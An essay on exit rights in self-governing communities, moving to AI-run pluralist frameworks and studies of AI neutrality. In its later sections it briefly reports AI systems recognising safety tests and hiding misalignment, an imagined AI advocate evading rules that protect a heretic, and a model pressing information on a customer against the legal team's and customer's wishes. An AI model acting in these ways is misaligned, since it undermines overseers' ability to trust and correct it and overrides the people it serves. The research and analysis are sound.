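In *Culture and Equality* (2001), Brian Barry argues that adults should be free to run their associations as they like, provided that participation is voluntary, which it is not if the costs of leaving are too high. He distinguishes three kinds of cost. A Catholic who leaves the Church bears an intrinsic cost, the loss of its sacraments, which no government can supply. Associative costs come from other people doing what they have every right to do, such as no longer inviting the leaver to dinner. External costs are those the group has no right to impose, such as being dismissed from an ordinary job for changing religion. Barry holds that the state should prevent or compensate for external costs.

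The line between associative and external costs is hard to draw in a close community. Randy Wall, an estate agent in Calgary, said he lost much of his business after his congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses expelled him, because members would no longer deal with him. Each customer was free to choose another agent, but their combined choices could ruin his business. In 2018 Canada's Supreme Court refused to review the expulsion. It reasoned that judicial review concerns the legality of state decisions, according to Canadian Lawyer's *SCC says courts can't decide procedural fairness of religious organizations*.

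It is also useful to separate the costs by kind, because a state can do much more about some than others.

| Cost of leaving | Example | What a state can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | Lina Joy needed a sharia court's certificate to leave Islam | Let people leave by their own declaration | Somebody must still settle the marriage and the children |
| Economic | An excommunicated Armenian lost his livelihood | Forbid dismissal, provide housing and training | Customers and relatives may stay away |
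| Educational | An Amish child leaves school early | Require schooling and information about other lives | Parents still have most influence |
| Psychological | A wife would lose her family, her friends and perhaps her hope of salvation | Pay for refuges and advice | Most of the loss |

Kukathas can readily accept removing legal barriers to leaving, since a community that holds people by law relies on the state's help. He and his critics disagree about the other three kinds of barrier.

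### A child

Suppose a thirteen-year-old girl belongs to a community that takes girls out of school at fourteen and expects them to marry at eighteen. She has never met anyone who left. On her eighteenth birthday she has a full legal right to leave, but she has little schooling and no money, and she knows no one outside the community.

The United States Supreme Court dealt with part of this problem in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). State law required children to attend school until sixteen, but Amish parents had refused to send theirs after the eighth grade, at about fourteen. The court sided with the parents. Justice Douglas, who dissented in part, objected that not all of the children had been asked what they wanted. He wrote that a child who hoped to become a pianist or an astronaut might lose the chance for good.

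Kukathas admits that children are a difficulty for any theory of liberty, because parents everywhere restrict them without their consent. He can also reply that somebody has to decide for a child, and that governments have often decided badly. Canada and Australia took Indigenous children from their families in the name of the children's welfare and did them terrible harm.

That history is a strong argument against removing children but a much weaker one against two more years of school or a visit from a teacher. The girl's right to leave at eighteen depends on what she learned before then, and she could not have appointed anyone to speak for her. Kukathas's position fails by its own standard in this case, unless he adds Nozick's requirement that children learn what alternatives exist. Adding it would give an outside authority a say in how every community raises its children.

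### Property held in common

The Hutterites are a Christian sect who farm in colonies and own nothing privately. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), members expelled from a Manitoba colony for apostasy asked for a share of the assets they had helped to build. Kymlicka reports their complaint that they could not leave without abandoning everything, "even the clothes on their backs".

The Supreme Court of Canada ruled for the colony because the men had agreed to its rules and common property was part of its religion. Justice Pigeon dissented, arguing that freedom of religion includes the freedom to change religion, so a church cannot make rules that take this freedom away. He thought it "as nearly impossible as can be" for a colony's members to reject its teachings. In a later tax appeal, Judge Thurlow applied the majority's ruling and found that members had no right to the farm's profits, individually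 or together, and were entitled only to subsistence.

The case seems to support Kukathas, because Hutterites join by baptism as adults and accept the rules then. Giving every leaver an equal share could also destroy the community that the others joined. In a hypothetical colony of 100 people with land and equipment worth 10 million dollars, 20 people leaving with equal shares would be owed 2 million dollars. The colony would probably have to sell fields to raise the money, and the loss would fall on the members who kept their promise.

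But members who consented at baptism had grown up in the colony, with no property and little knowledge of any other work. Twenty years later, at forty, a member may have worked full time all his life and have no savings. Neither outcome in the lawsuit suited this situation well. The law could require the colony to pay each leaver a modest fixed sum, enough for a few months' rent and some training, or the government could pay it. That would make leaving easier without breaking up the farm. Kukathas would object to forcing the colony to pay, though he would have less reason to object to charity or outside help.

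Canadian courts have at least required colonies to follow a fair procedure when expelling members. In *Lakeside Colony v. Hofer* (1992), a colony's lawyers had told Daniel Hofer Sr. and others to leave its land before a higher church court was due to hear the matter. The Supreme Court of Canada held the expulsion invalid because Hofer had not received proper notice. Because this requirement only protects members who want to stay, it does not help those who want to leave.

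### Shachar's joint governance

Ayelet Shachar's *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001) objects that a bare right of exit leaves a woman to choose between her culture and her rights. It proposes that the state and the community each hold part of the power to govern her. Shachar's preferred version, transformative accommodation, has three rules.

- Divide each area of law into parts. Family law, for example, decides who is married and who belongs to the community, but it also decides who gets the house, the income and the children.
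- Let neither the state nor the community control all the parts.
- Give members clear points at which they can move a part of their case from one authority to the other if the first has failed them.

In a hypothetical divorce, the community's religious court will not end the marriage without the husband's agreement. That court has authority over the marriage itself, and a civil court over property, maintenance and custody. The wife asks both for help. The civil judge divides what the couple earned and orders her husband to support the children, but her husband refuses the religious divorce.

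Under a bare right of exit, she would have to leave the community or wait. Under Shachar's rules, she waits only until a date fixed in advance, say a year after her request. If the religious court has found no remedy by then, she can take the question of the marriage to the civil court as well. The religious judges know this, so they have a reason to press the husband or reinterpret the rule before that date.

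If she has meanwhile left the religion, the civil court can still decide the property and the children under the same law as before, and she can move the question of the marriage itself to that court too. Her husband keeps his standing in the community. This handles a marriage divided by religion better than most of the historical arrangements did, because a change of faith does not affect who gets the property.

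The Ottoman evidence supports Shachar's expectation that competition can change communal law. But leaders may instead try to close the other route, as Egypt's churches have done with their family bill. Shachar recognised the related danger that a community under pressure may become stricter to defend its identity.

Dividing the law also does not stop people from trading rights under one part for concessions under the other, as Israeli wives do when they give up property for a *get*, a Jewish religious divorce. Israel is not a full test of the scheme, because couples who marry there have no switching point. But even if they had one, a civil court could end a Jewish wife's marriage only under state law, not under Jewish law. The scheme is meant to help women like her, who are attached to their religion and badly treated by it.

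But a civil court can put pressure on the husband. Since 1990, Canadian judges have been able to refuse to hear a spouse who is blocking the other's religious remarriage. In *Bruker v. Marcovitz* (2007), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld damages of 47,500 dollars against a man who had promised his wife a *get* and then withheld it for fifteen years.

### Ontario's dispute over religious arbitration

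Ontario's Arbitration Act of 1991 let people take a civil dispute to an arbitrator of their choice, who could apply religious law. The courts would enforce the result. Some Jewish and Muslim families used it for years with little public notice. In late 2003 Syed Mumtaz Ali, a retired lawyer, announced an Islamic Institute of Civil Justice and suggested that good Muslims would be bound to use it.

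Opponents, including the Canadian Council of Muslim Women, argued that families would pressure wives into agreeing to arbitration and that recent immigrants might not know their rights under Canadian law. The government asked Marion Boyd, a former attorney general, to review the matter. Her December 2004 report found no evidence that arbitration systematically discriminated against women, though arbitrators worked in private and there was little evidence of any kind. The report recommended keeping religious arbitration with safeguards such as independent legal advice, screening for domestic violence and written records.

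Ontario abandoned the compromise after it drew protests. In September 2005 the premier, Dalton McGuinty, promised "one law for all Ontarians". Under an act passed in February 2006, a family arbitration is binding only if the arbitrator applies Canadian law. People can still ask a rabbi or an imam to settle a dispute, but no court will enforce the decision as an arbitration award.

This was only a partial test of joint governance, and in one respect Ontario divided the law in the reverse of the way Shachar proposes. Only a court could end a civil marriage, while a religious arbitrator could decide property and support, which Shachar would keep from the community's sole control. A wife also had no fixed point at which she could move her case, although courts could set awards aside on some grounds. The dispute ended before the proposed institute had any record to judge, so it is better evidence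 about politics. Once the public distrusted one community's tribunal, the government found it easier to close the option to every religion than to supervise it.

In *Privatizing Diversity* (2008), Shachar argued that the ban would not stop families from using unofficial tribunals, and that nobody would oversee how those tribunals treated women. That risk is real, but the ban also protects wives by letting them ignore rulings that a court would once have enforced. Which effect matters more depends on how many women obey such rulings because a court would enforce them and how many because of their relatives, and nobody collected those figures.

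Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, argues that theorists have overlooked how the state helps make women and girls vulnerable within minorities, and have therefore missed options that would serve them better. Ontario's courts were willing to enforce religious arbitration awards for over a decade, and American law lets Amish parents end their daughters' schooling at fourteen. A government can withdraw this kind of help without forcibly intervening in a community. It can do much less about the kind of pressure that led Shah Bano to disown her court victory.

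## Proposals for self-governing communities under an AI-backed framework, 2014 to 2026

Nozick wanted a central authority to protect everyone's right to leave a community, but he said little about who would run it. Scott Alexander imagined such an authority in more detail in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. Writers on advanced AI have since drawn on its design, though the essay is not about AI, and some would have AI systems do part of the authority's work.

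The main proposals do not discuss Ottoman millets, colonial personal law or today's religious courts, so the comparisons with those regimes do not come from the proposals. Their historical examples include American segregation and the Peace of Westphalia, the 1648 settlement often credited with the idea of state sovereignty.

### Archipelago and its government

Alexander starts from a difficulty in liberalism. If a government may stop only violence and theft, it cannot act against cigarette advertisements, even though they lead more people to smoke. If it may also stop indirect harms, opponents of gay marriage and opponents of religious schools can each claim that what they dislike harms society, and people return to fighting over whose values the government should enforce.

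His answer is to let people who disagree live apart. In his story, a wizard reveals an unknown chain of islands and gives a free ship to any group large enough to found a colony. Each community usually has a charter and admits only people who agree with it. One might ban flag-burning and another might ban ethnic slurs. Above them stands a united government, UniGov, with these duties:

- Peace. The communities pay for a joint military, which stops any of them from invading another.
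- Spillovers. If one community's carbon emissions threaten the rest, UniGov makes it stop.
- Outside influence. Each community decides how much contact it wants with the others, and nobody may broadcast to it against its wishes.
- Exit. Anyone can go to a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket out. UniGov destroys any city that uses even slight coercion to keep a person there.
- Children. UniGov enforces strict laws on child-rearing. Every child also takes a class from a UniGov teacher about the other communities and how to reach them.
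- Taxes. People who use a high-tax community's schools for their children and then move away may have to pay extra tax afterwards.

The duties regarding outside influence and children work against each other. A community can keep out all films and television sets, but it must admit a government teacher who tells its children about the neighboring island.

Alexander does not think the scheme is practical. There is no empty archipelago, and few Americans use the exit rights they already have. Hardly any move to Canada, or even to another state, for its policies, because their families, jobs and property keep them where they are. He recommends smaller steps, such as letting a conservative Christian law school in Canada set its own rules, and letting people form subcultures, especially online.

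Critics object that the essay uses the wizard and UniGov to assume away every hard problem. It does not explain who commands the military, who writes the children's lessons, or what the islanders can do if UniGov abuses its power. The islanders pay taxes to UniGov, but Alexander never mentions voting. "In my fantasy", he writes, they are intensely patriotic about the arrangement.

The objection about UniGov is sound. Past rulers of self-governing communities had a religion, a treasury or an electorate to consider, and this heavily influenced how they treated converts and dissenters, whereas Alexander's government has no interests of its own. Some critics go further and argue that a story with a wizard in it cannot guide politics in a world without one. That is less fair, because Alexander offers Archipelago only as a pure case to compare real societies with.

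### Communities after superintelligence

The philosopher William MacAskill has connected Archipelago with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at everything. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, he argues that nobody knows what an ideal society would look like, so people should aim for a good intermediate stage. He calls this stage viatopia, a society "on track for a near-best future".

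A longer version with notes, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, defines a viatopia more exactly as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, which MacAskill places at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. To use invented numbers, if that outcome is worth 100, a society needs an expected value of at least 50 to qualify. A society with a 60 percent chance of a future worth 90 and a 40 percent chance of one worth nothing qualifies, with an expected value of 54. With even odds, its expected value would be 45, which is too low.

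Viatopia is a goal rather than a plan for self-governing communities, but MacAskill says in a note that Nozick's framework could be one version of it, and calls Archipelago similar. The core idea of his own variant is that free individual choice would let the best societies prevail over time.

This gives communal autonomy an unusual purpose. Ottoman and colonial governments mostly wanted revenue and order from the communities, and the communities' leaders wanted to keep their members. MacAskill, by contrast, wants weaker communities to lose members. But it is doubtful that people would move for the right reasons. The Suryani villagers who registered with other churches, for example, were probably looking for lower taxes.

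MacAskill has not settled what AI would do in a viatopia. According to the summary *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, he leaves open how widely to share power and whether humans, AIs or future generations should hold it. He compares the task to the American Constitutional Convention, which established a way of making decisions and left room for experiment.

### Defences that trap people

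Free movement could also destroy the variety it depends on if one culture attracted or absorbed everybody. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) examines this risk in a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any intellectual work a person can. The paper describes four outcomes for such a world, set by high and low values of two variables. Cultural integrity is a community's ability to keep its way of life as newcomers arrive and children grow up. Membrane permeability is how easily people and ideas cross its borders.

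| | Borders mostly closed | Borders mostly open |
|---|---|---|
| Strong cultures | Meta-dystopian enclosure: communities last, but nobody can leave | Meta-utopian uplift: communities last, and people can move between them |
| Weak cultures | Cultural collapse: communities lose their character and nothing new replaces it | Monocultural takeover: one culture absorbs the rest |

Ramsahoye wants strong cultures and open borders, but thinks AI could make it harder to keep both. A state or movement could use AI to write propaganda tailored to each person's weaknesses. A frightened community could respond by having AI screen every message from outside. In the extreme case, the community could create minds that never want to leave.

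Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote one part of the paper, calls the resulting dilemma the symmetry problem. A community that opens its borders risks being absorbed, but one that closes them to protect its culture also traps its members, suppresses dissent and cuts itself off from moral ideas it might learn from. Aggarwal concludes that a stable middle position exists only if defences can be selective, and considers it an open question whether they can.

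The dilemma is older than AI. From the 1690s, the Ottoman government helped the Armenian patriarch stop Catholic missionaries from converting members of his church. The threat to the church was real, but protecting it harmed the Armenians who wanted to become Catholics. A selective filter would need to block manipulation and allow honest persuasion, but a patriarch and a missionary would disagree about which was which.

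Ramsahoye also proposes to contain "expansionist" cultures, and to exclude or even eliminate them if defences against them prove too weak, but does not explain how to identify such a culture. Christianity and Islam both seek converts, and a rule broad enough to stop a movement from taking over the world could also cover the American missionaries who opened a school in Istanbul.

Under Ramsahoye's proposal, communities keep their sovereignty only if they let people enter and leave, so somebody has to judge whether they do. The paper proposes a democratic world federation, with non-violent intervention against communities that lock people in. Ramsahoye favors a middle course between too much intervention and too little, called "autopoetic alignment", but acknowledges that it is underspecified.

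### An enforcer nobody can leave

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, sorts hopeful visions of the future into five rough categories. In the one it labels liberal pluralist, no person, group or AI may impose its values on others, and the right of exit is the main protection.

The survey notes that this right needs a "non-exitable enforcement layer", meaning a higher body whose authority no community can leave. If a community locks its gates, that body has to be able to open them. A community that could withdraw from that body's authority could do so just before locking its gates.

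The author does not consider this fatal, because ordinary liberal states already act as enforcers. But after AGI, the enforcer might have to restrain parties far more capable than others, and the survey finds no clear account of which institution could do that. The enforcer would also have to decide when protecting a member becomes interference with a community, for example in religious education or family life.

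Digital minds would require the enforcer to have even broader powers. If someone could build a mind that never wanted to leave, however badly its life went, a right of exit would be useless to it. The enforcer would therefore have to control which kinds of minds people may create. A girl who grows up hearing that good women obey faces a similar problem, but the digital mind's case is more extreme because its builder could make sure that it never changed its mind.

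Another worry is that a rule against imposing permanent rules would itself be permanent. The survey suggests making the framework hard but not impossible to amend, like a constitution, though a rule that is hard enough to amend is permanent in practice. The survey still favours pluralism because a framework with many options leaves more chance of correcting a mistake than one answer for everybody.

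The comparison with ordinary states offers limited reassurance, because people can leave a state. The Egyptian professor Nasr Hamid Abu Zayd escaped a court's ruling by moving to the Netherlands, Lebanese couples marry in Cyprus, and Jews from Spain settled in the Ottoman Empire. In each case, there was another government outside the enforcer's control. A framework that covered the whole world would remove this option, so its mistakes would be harder to escape than those of a state.

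### Many authorities instead of one

Some writers would rather not have a single enforcer. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that rational people would agree on one set of values given enough time and information. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in their own names. Their image of society comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a quilt from many different pieces.

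Their proposal concerns how AI systems should behave more than who should govern. They argue that an AI should learn what is appropriate in each setting, as a person learns what they can say at work and at a comedy club. Communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use, and the systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval. Users, app developers, platforms and regulators should share authority over the systems, so that no single body can dominate.

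This avoids UniGov, but gives part of its role to the AI provider. Leibo and colleagues expect that many specialised systems could be built from one general model, whose provider would keep basic safety limits on all of them. They also argue that supposedly neutral ethical principles always carry assumptions from a particular moral tradition, including the designers' own. By that argument, the provider's limits are not neutral either. British judges in Africa similarly tested custom against "natural justice" but applied a British idea of it. Some limits are still necessary, but calling them safety limits does not settle whose moral assumptions they carry.

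The proposal also needs someone to speak for each community. Colonial officials in Africa asked older men what the custom was, and the answers often favored older men. An AI that learns from a community's disapproval could reproduce this bias even if it consulted no one, because communities disapprove of dissenters. It might learn, for example, that a wife who questions the elders is behaving inappropriately.

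Overlapping authorities have a mixed record too. Orthodox Christian and Jewish families in Ottoman cities benefited because they could choose between a communal court and the kadi. But when Malaysia's civil and sharia courts gave opposite orders about Indira Gandhi's children, the police did nothing for years. Leibo and colleagues rely on courts, legislatures and habits of compromise to manage such conflicts, but do not explain which authority would prevail when compromise fails.

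### What the AI would do

AI could do several jobs in these schemes, and a system that does one well may not be trustworthy in another. The most developed idea is to give each person an AI representative. Seb Krier, who co-wrote the quilt paper, describes one in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. The economist Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute privately if bargaining were cheap enough, and Krier thinks AI agents could make it so.

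In one of Krier's examples, a parent's agent charges delivery trucks for entering a street where a child with asthma lives. Each truck's agent compares the charge with the cost of a longer route. If a neighbour goes into labour, the agents drop the charge and clear the road for her. Agents could also form coalitions for poor residents, check whether people kept their agreements, and hold money until they did. Obadia (2026), in a programme document for the British research agency ARIA, also expects agents to negotiate and verify on people's behalf.

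Representing people faithfully is also risky, because some people want to control others. *The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) would give everyone an AI advocate and a separate utopia. In the comments, Thomas Cederborg imagined a man, Bob, who believes that a moral AI must punish heretics. Bob's advocate would look for ways around the rules that protect Steve, a heretic, and it would be cleverer than the people who wrote them. Roko replied that other AIs would check for aggression and that living apart would prevent most conflicts, but conceded having no fully satisfactory answer.

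The objection is serious even though the example is fanciful. Patriarch Matteos sincerely believed that he should expel the Armenian Protestants, and an AI that represented him faithfully would have helped him do it.

| Writer or work | What AI would do | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander | Nothing, since UniGov does everything | Who controls UniGov |
| MacAskill | Undecided, though AIs might hold some power | Who makes the big decisions, and how |
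| Ramsahoye | Represent cultures and mediate between them | Who chooses the representatives, and which cultures need containing |
| *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* | Help groups to negotiate and coordinate | What institution could enforce exit against the powerful |
| Leibo and colleagues | Follow each community's norms within the provider's limits | Who speaks for a community, and who prevails in a deadlock |
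| Krier | Represent individuals, bargain, monitor and help enforce agreements | How to hold politically powerful people to their promises |
| Roko | Represent individuals and police aggression | How to balance the advocates against the police |

### The divided marriage in Archipelago

In Archipelago, if the wife leaves her community and her husband stays, she goes to the embassy and UniGov flies her to another island the next day. No earlier regime let a dissenter leave so quickly and safely. UniGov would do the same if she were leaving a different religion or if the husband left instead, so it passes the test of reversing the case.

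Alexander gives no rule for the marriage or the house when a wife moves to another island without her spouse. Her old island may still treat her as married while her new one lets her marry again. If the old island's charter gives all the couple's property to the spouse who stays, she arrives with nothing, like the expelled Hutterites.

Children are the hardest problem for a right to leave, because an older child can ask to go but a two-year-old cannot. Suppose a mother leaves an island and its court gives the children to the father because she left. UniGov has promised to destroy any city that coerces people into staying, and a mother who expects to lose her children if she leaves is being coerced. If UniGov treats the ruling as coercion, whichever parent leaves can take the children, but otherwise every community can use children to keep their parents from leaving. UniGov therefore needs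 a custody law, and any law it chooses will favour one side.

Ramsahoye's version of UniGov could add a parliament of AI agents that represent cultures, settle disputes and look for a blend of values that everyone can accept. The couple's two communities would each have an agent there. If the old community holds that children belong with its members, its agent should argue for that, because the agent's job is to represent the culture accurately. The wife would have no agent of her own. The Internet Government, the project Ramsahoye recommends as a starting point, describes itself as representing "perspectives, not people".

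Two cultures could easily agree on a rule that suits them both but not a dissenting woman in one of them, as De thinks Hindu and Muslim leaders did over India's divorce act of 1939. Ramsahoye's parliament could include agents for dissenters, but somebody would have to decide which dissenters to represent.

A personal advocate of the kind Krier describes would at least represent the wife's interests. It could find out what she was entitled to and negotiate without tiring or being intimidated. But a bargain depends on what each side can do if the talks fail, and a better negotiator would not take away an Israeli husband's power to refuse his wife a religious divorce. Krier would use equal votes instead of money for some community decisions, but this would not settle a custody dispute between two parents, because their votes would tie.

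### Membership, children and disputes between islands

Alexander's communities begin with people who have agreed to a charter, while most historical regimes assigned people to a community at birth. This difference lasts for one generation, because the founders' children are born into a community whose charter they did not agree to.

The capital is a more lasting improvement. Anyone can live there, including people who want no particular way of life, whereas the Ottoman government had no place for a Christian who belonged to no church. Greek civil law now offers Muslims in Western Thrace a similar alternative, but a widow there can use it without moving. In Archipelago, each island has its own laws, so anyone who wants to escape even one rule has to leave home.

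Other islands can turn away someone who leaves her own. Ramsahoye would protect people's ability to join a community as well as leave one, which helps those who leave but makes it harder for a small community to keep its character. The rabbinical courts show how exclusion can harm people, because their power to decide who is Jewish leaves many immigrants unable to marry in Israel.

Under the historical regimes, disputes about children were over which parent's religion a child should have, whereas Alexander wants the child to know about all the alternatives. But UniGov's lesson always begins with UniGov's own capital, which he calls inoffensive and neutral. Conservative Christian parents might see this as teaching the rulers' religion in every school. The Ottoman sultan also ruled many communities and kept one, Islam, open to everybody. Alexander's capital is much fairer because people can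 leave it again, but it would still benefit from being first on every child's list. A set of rules related to *everything is okay*, a short story about a utopia run by AI, allows no children because, its writer explains, "they're too hard for me to figure out".

Living on separate islands would prevent many disputes between members of different communities, but not those over trade, inheritance or marriage. UniGov's listed duties, such as preventing invasion and pollution between islands, do not clearly cover a merchant who fails to pay a supplier on another island. Like the Ottoman and colonial governments, UniGov would need rules for contracts and marriages between communities, and each island would have a reason to want those rules modeled on its own law.

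## Whether an AI system could be a neutral enforcer: the evidence to 2026

Unlike past rulers, an AI system has no religion, treasury or electorate of its own, which is much of the appeal of letting AI do part of UniGov's work. But people mean different things when they call an enforcer neutral:

- Even application. The enforcer gives the same answer in cases that differ only in irrelevant ways, such as the wording of a petition.
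- Neutral content. The rule itself favours no community.
- No stake. The enforcer gains nothing from either result.

An enforcer can have one of these without the others. Istanbul's kadis applied the rule on testimony strictly, but its content favoured Muslims.

An AI system could in principle apply rules evenly, and researchers can test whether it does. It is harder to tell whether the system has a stake in the outcome. A model has no relatives in the case and collects no court fees, and LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that an artificial system has no inherent values, only the objectives people program into it. But those people have interests, and LaCroix adds that a system can perform almost perfectly and transparently while serving one group at another's expense. A system may also have aims its programmers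 did not intend. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which systems recognised safety tests and sometimes concealed that they were misaligned.

Neutrality is hardest to achieve in the content of rules. If two communities each claim the children of a divided marriage, any custody rule will disappoint at least one of them.

### Three targets for pluralistic alignment

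Developers commonly train a model by asking people which of two answers they prefer and rewarding the model for the kind of answer they choose. When people disagree, this usually produces a single averaged standard. In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues proposed three alternative targets for pluralistic alignment, which could be applied to a question such as whether a divorced woman may remarry.

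- Under Overton pluralism, named after the range of opinions a society considers acceptable, the system sets out the reasonable views, including the Catholic and the Islamic ones.
- Under steerable pluralism, the system can take one view on request and answer as, say, a Catholic canon lawyer would.
- Under distributional pluralism, the system's answers match the population's spread of views. If 70 percent of people accept remarriage, so do 70 percent of its answers.

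Steerable pluralism is the closest to communal law, because the system judges each person by their own community's standards. Showing the range of views would suit an adviser, but it does not produce a ruling. Matching the population's distribution of views would be alarming in a judge, because on identical facts seven wives in ten would get permission to remarry and the other three would be refused.

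Steerable pluralism does not specify who chooses the system's setting. If a community's elders choose it and a wife cannot change it, the system enforces their law on her. Letting her choose another setting would give her something like the right that Muslims in Western Thrace now have to refuse the mufti's jurisdiction.

### Whose values current models reflect

A system that judges by a community's standards has to know those standards and keep its own defaults out of the judgment. Research reviewed in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) finds that models often reflect the norms of one group, usually a Western one. In one of these studies, Yan Tao and colleagues (2024) compared the answers of five OpenAI models with national survey data. All five gave answers resembling those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers told the models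 to answer as someone from a particular country, the three newest came closer to that country's answers for 71 to 81 percent of countries.

That is a large improvement from a single instruction, and companies have released much stronger models since. But a model that matched Lebanon's average answers perfectly could still misrepresent most of the country's 18 recognised communities.

Later experiments cast doubt on survey results of this kind. In 2025 Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that the results often changed when the researcher presented the questions differently. A model's agreement with a culture on some issues also did not predict its agreement on others, and models behaved erratically when told to take a culture's perspective. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, quotes their warning that "narrow experiments and a selective assessment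 of evidence" can give an incomplete picture. A model that described Maronite marriage law correctly might therefore still misstate Maronite views on custody.

Models may also understand a value without giving it much weight. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) compared models' predictions of what people would do in dilemmas involving personal relationships with the models' own decisions. Loyalty was more prominent in the predictions. The paper suggests that a policy of systematically giving loyalty less weight may be "internally coherent yet culturally selective". A wife who wants to leave her community might welcome such a judge, but the community's elders could reasonably call it biased.

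### Whether models judge like cases alike

Even application is the easiest kind of neutrality to measure. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, gave nine models three dilemmas, each with two defensible answers:

- A monitoring system detects a chemical leak. It can intervene at once or wait for legal review, as its instructions require.
- A support agent can recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who previously refused an upgrade because of the cost.
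- A financial company's agent can answer a customer's question about data policies directly or send a link, as the company prefers.

The researchers wrote five versions of each dilemma with the same facts in different words, and five levels of seriousness, such as a larger spill or a higher price. They ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times. In another 1,000 runs per dilemma, they made one option clearly right by adding that everyone involved wanted it and the relevant authorities allowed it. The total was 10,500 runs for each model.

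They then scored each model on four criteria. Rewording should not change its decision. The decision may change as the stakes rise, but it should not switch back and forth. The model should not choose as if at random, and it should take an option when everyone agrees on it. The combined score is the geometric mean of the four scores, so a zero on any one makes it zero. The table gives the scores of five of the nine models, and the largest change that rewording alone made to how often each model chose an action.

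| Model | Chemical leak | Data policy | Expensive plan | Largest change from rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 88 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 99 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 73 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 77 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 97 points |

Eight of the nine models changed their responses by more than 50 percentage points on at least one dilemma. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took action in nearly every run with one wording and in almost none with another, although the facts were the same. This would be a serious fault in a court, because a husband and wife will not describe their marriage in the same words, and the result could depend on who wrote the better petition.

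The 99-point figure is a worst case, and three dilemmas are too few to rank the models. Some models were also consistent in a separate test about insider trading, where Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused to break the law in all 27,000 reworded runs. Libert and colleagues point out that these models may have learned to recognise the scenario, which was already published. In the same test, Llama 3.3 broke the law in between 0 and 88.7 percent of runs, depending on details such as the company's name.

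A high score also does not measure whether the rule is fair. On data policies, Claude Sonnet nearly always answered the customer and Kimi followed the company's preference 85 to 90 percent of the time, yet they scored almost the same. A system that ruled for husbands in every contested divorce could also score well. The experiment did not vary anyone's religion, so it cannot show whether a model would treat a wife leaving Islam like a wife leaving Christianity. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same marriage case with the religions swapped.

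Firmness caused a different problem in some runs of the data-policy dilemma, where Claude Sonnet insisted on giving the information even after the legal team had reported errors in it and the customer had asked to read the policy online instead. An enforcer this firm might refuse a settlement that both spouses wanted.

### Whether one system can be fair to everyone

A perfectly consistent system would still have to choose whose rule to apply. Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mission Impossible*, argue that no single policy can satisfy every group. In their notation, M_g(c, a) is 1 if group g accepts action a in situation c, and 0 if it does not. A policy π(a | c) gives the probability of each action in that situation. It achieves universal moral alignment if it takes only actions that all groups accept:

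π(a | c) > 0 ⇒ M_g(c, a) = 1 for every group g

Habib and colleagues assume that each group judges consistently, that at least two groups disagree about some action, and that the system cannot avoid the conflict by refusing to act. They conclude that universal alignment is impossible.

This does not quite follow. Suppose one community accepts divorce and another rejects it, but both accept a separation in which the husband supports his wife. The system can then choose an option acceptable to both, even though they disagree about divorce. The conclusion holds only when no option is acceptable to everyone, as happens when two communities each insist on raising the same child in their own religion. The argument therefore applies to fewer cases than its wording suggests.

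The assumption that refusing to act can favor one side is reasonable for an enforcer. If a court declines to rule on a wife's request for a divorce, she stays married, as her husband wanted.

The argument also assumes that each group has a view on every case, whoever the parties are. If the description of a case includes the parties' community, one policy can apply Catholic rules to Catholics and Islamic rules to Muslims, which is essentially how personal law works. This satisfies everyone as long as each community cares only about its own members. It can fail if people also have preferences about how others live. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen showed that a rule letting each person decide some private matters can then conflict with what everybody would prefer. The policy also fails if the parties belong to different communities, or if a person, such as a convert or dissenter, denies that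 a community has any claim on her. Communities still disagree about these cases, which are the ones that reach the enforcer.

Habib and colleagues also show that a compromise can fail every group at once. Suppose each of N communities gives its favourite ruling a value of 1 and every other ruling a value of ε, and considers the system acceptable only if its rulings are worth at least τ on average. If the system chooses each community's favourite equally often, every community gets an average of

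(1 + (N − 1)ε) / N

If ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.4, the average with three communities is 0.4, which is just enough. With four, it falls to 0.325, and nobody finds the system acceptable.

They present this lottery as the result of maximising total welfare, but in their example, always picking one community's favourite gives the same total. The lottery therefore follows from requiring equal treatment, not from maximising welfare. A system trained only to maximise approval could just as easily favour one community permanently, probably the largest.

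*Unified AI alignment is impossible*, a 2026 manuscript by some of the researchers behind the consistency experiment, makes the related argument that a single system cannot be fair to multiple stakeholders. It argues that one requirement survives the impossibility results: the system should choose an option that all stakeholders prefer and all relevant authorities permit. This requirement is sensible, but stakeholders who all prefer the same option rarely need an enforcer. The researchers' institute, the Aithos Foundation, considers a single universal value system undesirable as well as impossible.

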